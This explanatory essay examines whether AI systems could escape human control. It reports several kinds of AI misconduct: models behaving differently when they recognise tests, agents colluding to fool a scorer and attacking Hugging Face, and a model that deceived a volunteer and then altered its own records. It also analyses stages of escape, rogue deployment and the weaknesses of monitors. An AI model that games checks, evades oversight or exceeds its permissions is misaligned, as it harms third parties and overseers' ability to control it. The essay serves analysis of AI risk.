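| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Written remarks | 1–2 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, behavioural audits | Written remarks | 10–15 per cent |
| Experimental models | Written remarks | 20.6 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, behavioural tests | Internal activity | 29 per cent |
| Claude, coding benchmark | Internal activity | 26 per cent |
| Claude, tests involving destructive code | Internal activity | 16 per cent |
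| Claude, real conversations | Internal activity | Under 1 per cent |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. The last three are the most informative, and they indicate that the model distinguishes tests from real use far better than chance, though it still fails to recognize most tests. Models also do well when someone asks them directly. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, which found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real use.

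It is less clear that the ability grows steadily with a model's size. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights* argues that it does, but a comparison of 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families found a much less regular pattern.

To find out whether recognising a test changes how models behave, researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Hobbhahn explains that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about testing, and less common when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the remarks themselves. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may weigh several considerations at once, or that removing the visible remarks may not remove all of the awareness.

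This can make safety tests misleading. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. If it recognises a share w of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of r × (1 − w). If r is 10 per cent, they will measure 7 per cent when the model recognises three tests in ten, and 1 per cent when it recognises nine in ten. The measured rate is seven times lower in the second case, though the model behaves no better in real use.

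Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, expects that models' behaviour in tests "will soon provide almost no evidence" about how they will behave in new situations (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity for the same reason.

Kokotajlo's conclusion goes further than current measurements support. A model that recognised 26 per cent of tests and misbehaved in all the others would get caught in about three tests out of four. To pass reliably, it would also have to behave well whenever it was unsure, which would protect real users as long as real work looked like the tests. The danger is greater if a model can tell with confidence that a situation is *real*. Companies can make real situations harder to identify by building tests from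 records of actual use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents planned around oversight on a scale that surprised even people who had predicted such behavior. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave these figures to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

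Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July, and OpenAI announced ten days later that its own models were responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes the attack as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely on their own.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. One of them was Cotra, who had invented Alex four years earlier. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had wrongly expected to find a few agents that had got out separately, and had wrongly assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.

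The agents already had a general method for obtaining the answers. Many of their tasks were impossible to complete as intended. The agents expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had reached each answer in the approved way, so they worked on ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of the larger effort to fool the scorer, and said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

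The agents worked ambitiously and with technical skill because they were worried about a check that did not exist. An agent that understood the scoring could have handed in its answer and stopped. Their effort instead drew attention to cheating that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

This changes how steps 3 and 5 fit together, because hundreds of agents planned around overseers they had misjudged, whereas in the argument, a model first predicts its overseers accurately. Like the agents in Project Vend and the other business experiments, these agents handled technical work far better than they understood the people around them. Their poor foresight made them less likely to succeed, but it did not protect Hugging Face. In this case, better foresight might even have spared the company, because the agents would have had no reason to attack it.

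This gives little reassurance about the future, because the agents focused on a program they thought would mark their work and took much less care to hide from people. Cotra thought they could easily have been more secretive if they had focused on human investigators. Some of what they tried also affected records that a person might read. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, the agent disguised something it did. Cotra described these disguises as small and fairly obvious tests, but more extensive ones might have been harder to detect.

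The incident also poses a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument. They were right that the agents' basic goal, to pass an evaluation, was short-term, but that goal was enough to produce joint projects that outlasted individual agents. In their example of the AI programmer, a system rewarded separately for each task has no reason to accept a low score now for the sake of later gains. Yet Cotra found that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failure on their own tasks so that the rest could learn something.

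Nobody has established why. The agents may have learned teamwork from human writing or from training that rewarded cooperation. In either case, the reward for a single task would be a poor guide to what a model will do among thousands of copies of itself.

The numbers don't measure propensity. About 12 per cent of the agents joined the exchange of messages, but the other 88 per cent may never have come across it. More than half of those that joined took part in the attack, but they had all been reading one another's encouragement.

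The outside investigation was also narrow, concentrating on the week from 7 to 13 July. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents later got into OpenAI's own systems, and no independent account of that has appeared. The AI systems that the investigators used to help analyse the records tended to interpret the agents' behaviour too charitably. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, takes this as a failed test of whether people can rely on AI to defend them against AI. One hurried investigation can't settle that question, but it suggests that Barak and Edelman's AI assistants would need checking too.

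### Other incidents and tests

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a case before the attack in which OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the internet left about 18,000 posts on a German website, where they pooled answers and shared ways of getting past their restrictions. By September, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A list of incidents doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened.

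The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did publish the number of runs. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the institute examined 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

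In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer on a public software project to accept harmful code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

This is closer to step 5 than most of what happened at Hugging Face, because the agent was responding to a real person who had become suspicious. It also shows that ordinary human caution can still be effective. The conditions were unusual, though. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to test the limits of what the models could do, and some of its instructions contained errors. But agents in some runs exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as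 intended, so bad task design can't fully explain those runs.

However, Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than earlier models. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because Argon came close to the top score on Apollo's tests of the *ability* to sabotage AI research and outscored the human comparison group.

Apollo Research was less confident in that improvement than it would have liked, because Argon also remarked much more often that it was in a test. When asked whether this was an evaluation, the model greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. Part of the lower rate may therefore come from recognising tests, as in the example above where a model looks seven times safer without having changed. Still, some of the improvement may be real, and safety training is supposed to produce a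 model that can sabotage but usually doesn't. Step 5 is a claim about what models tend to do, and developers can probably influence that tendency even if they can't yet measure it well.

### "Rogue" or merely persistent?

The Senate subcommittee called its hearing *Rogue AI*, and many news reports also used the word "rogue". Techdirt objects that the term treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar complaint about the British tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker. She considers the incidents a new version of an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts that satisfy the letter of their instructions. She thinks the people who give such systems powerful tools and access are a greater danger.

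Hobbhahn points out that, across the incidents, agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes that looked useful. He told Stokel-Walker that the companies have every commercial reason to stop this "and they still can't do it". He doesn't think the science is mature enough to say whether the behaviour is inevitable.

Others see the beginnings of the aims that Cotra warned about. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes the attack as almost exactly what people had predicted, in several respects. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents knew their actions were outside the scope of their tasks and went ahead anyway. Cotra now thinks that another jump of this size in ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to attempt a lasting rogue deployment, meaning copies that run without the company's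 knowledge or permission.

Mitchell's description fits the request to find security flaws, but the evaluation did not ask agents to contact one another or attack an outside company. The agents knowingly exceeded their permission, and "rogue" is accurate if it means only that. Most of what they did still served the goal people gave them, so the word is misleading if it implies that they had abandoned that goal.

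*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* asks whether bad behaviour is an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give an AI system acceptable aims, when it is based on false beliefs that don't respond properly to evidence. At Hugging Face, a false belief about the scorer explains why the agents attacked, but not why they were willing to cheat, or to harm a third party to get away with it. Correcting the belief would not have removed that willingness.

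Excessive persistence at a task and misaligned aims should lead to different behaviour. An agent that is merely too persistent should stop once it has finished, and should rarely break rules when it has an easy legitimate route. The British runs in which agents exceeded their instructions unnecessarily count somewhat against persistence as the explanation, as do the agents that sacrificed their own results. An agent with lasting aims of its own should keep evading oversight after the task is over, or when doing so hurts its score. The public accounts of these incidents contain no clear example of such evasion. On present evidence, excessive persistence explains more of the behaviour than lasting hidden aims do, but not all of it.

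Over-persistence and misaligned aims need different remedies. Companies can reduce over-persistence by giving agents tasks they can complete, stating limits clearly and rewarding agents for stopping to ask. If a model has misaligned aims, penalising each violation they detect may teach it to hide the next one better.

However, an overseer may find the two harder to tell apart as tasks get longer. An agent that will do almost anything to finish a one-hour job has no reason to avoid a shutdown next week, but an equally persistent agent with a year-long job would have a reason to avoid interruption for the whole year.

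## What would escape from control take besides foresight?

To stay out of human control, an AI system would need computers to run on, money, long-term secrecy, cooperation between its copies, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. People currently supply or control all of these. Agents have broken out of their limits for days at a time, but there is no public evidence that any kept itself running for long without its developer's knowledge, or that people were unable to stop one. Whether step 6 comes true depends at least as much on what people hand over to AI systems as on how well those systems predict.

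### Three stages of escape

In a *brief breach*, an AI system does something its limits were meant to prevent, until people stop it or it has no work left to do. This has happened many times. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator.

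The Hugging Face attack was also a brief breach, despite its size. OpenAI had started the agents itself, and no public account describes any of them setting up copies to carry on after the evaluation. The defenders deserve little credit for how short it was, because most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't notice the attack until 19 July, when agents in a separate test set off an alarm in its own systems. Those agents had found access that the earlier ones left behind, so a breach can still have effects after the agents that caused it have stopped.

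The next stage is a *rogue deployment*, in which hidden copies keep running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a laboratory study that came close to one. Researchers gave a model access to code and weights (the numbers that make up the network) that they said were its own, and it copied them to new servers. Nobody has publicly documented a rogue deployment outside the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful one would be hidden. For example, the posts that OpenAI agents left on a German website in May and June 2026 became public only in September.

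The last stage is *escape from control*, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as those where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of emergencies on this distinction. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on a compromised system, people might not dare to turn it off, because doing so might do more harm in the first week than leaving it on.

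*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI system ending up in charge. A driver whose brakes fail, for example, loses control of the car without anyone else gaining it. Step 6, which nobody has observed, could therefore take less skill than a takeover would.

### What the later stages need

A breach may need only one gap in the defences, but a rogue deployment has to meet several needs for as long as it lasts. It needs constant computing power, and advanced models run on specialised chips in data centres that someone owns and pays to power. Copies hidden on their developer's machines would use capacity that somebody might notice was missing, while copies that moved elsewhere would have to pay for machines.

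In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other tasks involved in copying themselves. Current models are much more capable. They are still poor at business, and all 15 companies that agents started for Andon Labs lost money. But a model that can complete one freelance project in six to a professional standard could presumably earn some money.

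A rogue deployment is less likely to stay hidden the longer it runs. If investigators have a chance d of discovering it each day, its chance of staying hidden for T days is (1 − d)^T. If d is 1 per cent, that chance is 74 per cent for a month but only 3 per cent for a year. The daily chance of discovery may change if the deployment weakens the systems that look for it or the investigators improve.

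| Daily chance of discovery, starting at 1 per cent | Undetected after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | After a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Halves every 30 days | 74 per cent | 59 per cent | 55 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Stays the same | 74 per cent | 40 per cent | 16 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Doubles every 30 days | 74 per cent | 12 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |

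The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows why the first few months matter so much. In the top row, a deployment that survives for 90 days has a 93 per cent chance of never being found, whereas in the bottom row it is almost certain to be found within six months.

Cooperation between copies makes secrecy harder. Copies that work together have to communicate, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack left investigators a long record of their messages. Copies of one model also tend to have the same habits, so a clue that exposes one may expose the rest.

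Finally, somebody has to replace broken chips and keep the power on. A hidden deployment can rely on the data centre's staff, who do this anyway. One that openly defied its owners would need robots or willing people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible reasons someone might help on purpose. It adds that nobody knows how common these motives are or whether such people could direct future systems.

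### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worried about a system so intelligent that it could outwit everyone and invent overwhelming weapons. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems could win because there would be so many of them, even if they were no more intelligent than people. He assumes only that they can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and that for some reason they cooperate to overthrow humanity.

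The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from an earlier study by Cotra of how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that training would take 10^30 calculations and that one copy would then need 10^14 calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for:

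10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years. The developer could use the same computation to run 300 million copies for a year each. That number is equal to about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve troops in the US armed forces. If training had taken three months, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

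Karnofsky considers this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on each one. His figures assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run a copy was about ten times the figure he used, which by itself would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. But her central estimate of the computation needed for training was also higher, and Karnofsky says that using the central estimates throughout would give an even larger population, at a later date.

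The calculation is sound given its inputs, but its main condition is that models can do everything a remote worker can, and the results on freelance projects show that today's models can't yet. The largest coordinated group described in public, OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, was also only about one thirty-thousandth the size of Karnofsky's population, although companies run many more copies separately for their customers.

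The argument also assumes that the copies have hardware. Karnofsky explains why AI systems without bodies would be dangerous by comparing them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. But unlike those people, the copies would depend on machines that belong to their opponents.

Karnofsky replies that companies will run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable. The copies would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. They would then need at least one place safe from shutdown, perhaps obtained through human allies or disguised as ordinary work. He expects people to see some warning signs but doubts they would act in time, because the situation could escalate as quickly as a revolution, in which scattered unrest soon turns into open conflict.

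Karnofsky sees a different danger if people instead keep AI to a small share of the world's computers. A single escaped system would find plenty of hardware to copy itself onto and few rival AIs competing for it. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This argument is weaker, because the first system would have to escape, obtain resources and grow unnoticed without many other AIs to help it. That would take much more individual skill, which the argument was supposed to show was unnecessary.

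Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems share an aim. The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Some OpenAI agents made sacrifices for their group, but GPT-5.6 Sol tricked its rivals in Andon Labs' simulation. Copies of one model might well cooperate because they have identical networks. It is a much larger step to assume that systems from competing companies would all join the same side.

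His reply to people who hope for a balance of power depends on that step. He says the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of humans. This is true if all the AI systems cooperate against people. If a large share of them worked reliably for people, the defenders would also have many AI systems, along with legal ownership of the machines. They would still have to know which systems were reliable, and current tests can't establish that with confidence.

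### Cotra's forecast

Cotra described a faster route in August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. She forecast that by about the end of February 2027, agents built on the most advanced models would likely be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. The forecast is about capability, so it could be correct even if no agent ever tried.

Once established, the rogue agents could bring newer, more capable models into the group and try to make them serve its interests. Those models could weaken the company's security and monitoring, making the group harder to find. Meanwhile, the company would keep handing over work to AI, until the rogue agents in effect ran it and controlled how it built the next models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

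Cotra's route avoids most of the difficulties in Karnofsky's. The agents would need no property, income or hardware of their own, because the company would keep supplying everything. But they would depend heavily on secrecy, and the route works best if the chance of discovery falls over time, as in the top row of the table.

Cotra also judged that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, so the judgment is better read as alarm from someone who had seen the records. The later part of the path is also much less detailed than the beginning, with an account of how agents might come to run a company but little about how they would get from there to controlling an army.

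One reader listed possible means of takeover, including superhuman persuasion, a sudden coup by robots and weapons of mass destruction, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another replied that the six months applied only to the first step, the rogue deployment. That reading fits Cotra's text, which gives no date for a takeover.

Other readers doubted that the attack revealed much about AI. One asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. On this view, the attack is mainly evidence of careless containment. The objection is partly right, but it doesn't answer the forecast, which is about agents that work inside the company and need access to its systems to be useful.

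Another reader thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete a task. If so, they would have no reason to keep a deployment going afterwards. Most of the public evidence fits this view, so it seems the best objection to treating the forecast as a prediction of what agents will do, though it doesn't count against the claim that they will be able to do it.

More than half of the six months had passed by early December, and no company had publicly reported a lasting rogue deployment.

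### What the defenders have

The defenders' main advantage is that they own the machines and can turn them off. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

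OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains such models offline, can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order, and requires one safety review before staff can use a model and another before its public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

A system that halts output in 35 seconds could have ended the September incident in about 19 minutes, but 10,000 agents would still do about 3,000 hours of work in that time. Noticing a problem can also take far longer than stopping it. OpenAI took 12 days to notice what its agents had begun on 7 July, and a faster shutdown would not have shortened that delay. *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of the new system, says that models' output will stop even if the system itself fails, which should prevent a repeat of September's failed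 shutdown.

Working offline is a safeguard only until OpenAI's staff start using a model for their work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages, the company's source code and its infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. Cotra's path also begins at this stage, so OpenAI's strictest physical limit no longer applies when it is most needed to guard against her scenario.

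Karnofsky's scenario largely leaves out the AI systems that do much of the monitoring. At OpenAI, these systems read a model's written reasoning and look for warning signs in its internal activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it covers. OpenAI applies it to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

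These monitors can read far more than people can, but they may share the weaknesses of the models they watch, as the shopkeeper and its manager did in Project Vend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research that tries to build systems that predict events well but pursue no goals of their own. Such a system could help monitor agents, and its foresight would serve only the overseers because it would have no goal that might lead it to side with the agents.

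Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the model responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident, it decided to train a replacement for the model involved instead of resuming the run. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing this kind of training, but conceded that such evidence would be hard to make as rigorous as it is in aviation.

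But people can learn only from attempts they discover. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. That attack could have been a warning, but the public didn't hear of it until September. Cotra fears that future agents will cover their tracks better, or that companies will play down the problem, so there may not be another warning as clear as the one in July.

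### What official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". According to the report, loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and works in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The report found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible result.

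Some of the evidence for its conclusion is now out of date. The report observed that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and that their time horizons had doubled about every seven months. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, and agents have since worked for days on a single problem. The report also found that models that tried to undermine oversight typically failed in basic ways or got caught. But in July, hundreds of agents combined several of the abilities it discussed in real systems, and OpenAI took 12 days to notice.

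Its finding about persistence has held up better. The report said that models had kept themselves running against their developers' wishes only in certain laboratory settings, and no public incident has clearly changed that. Its verdict therefore still seems right about an irreversible loss of control, but it is much less reassuring about a temporary rogue deployment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, is the closest thing to a later official assessment, though it sets research priorities and does not reassess the risk. It recommends tracking the abilities that would come before a loss of control, such as copying oneself without help and resisting shutdown. It also warns that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems. A system released this way would not need to deceive its overseers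 or plan a way past them.
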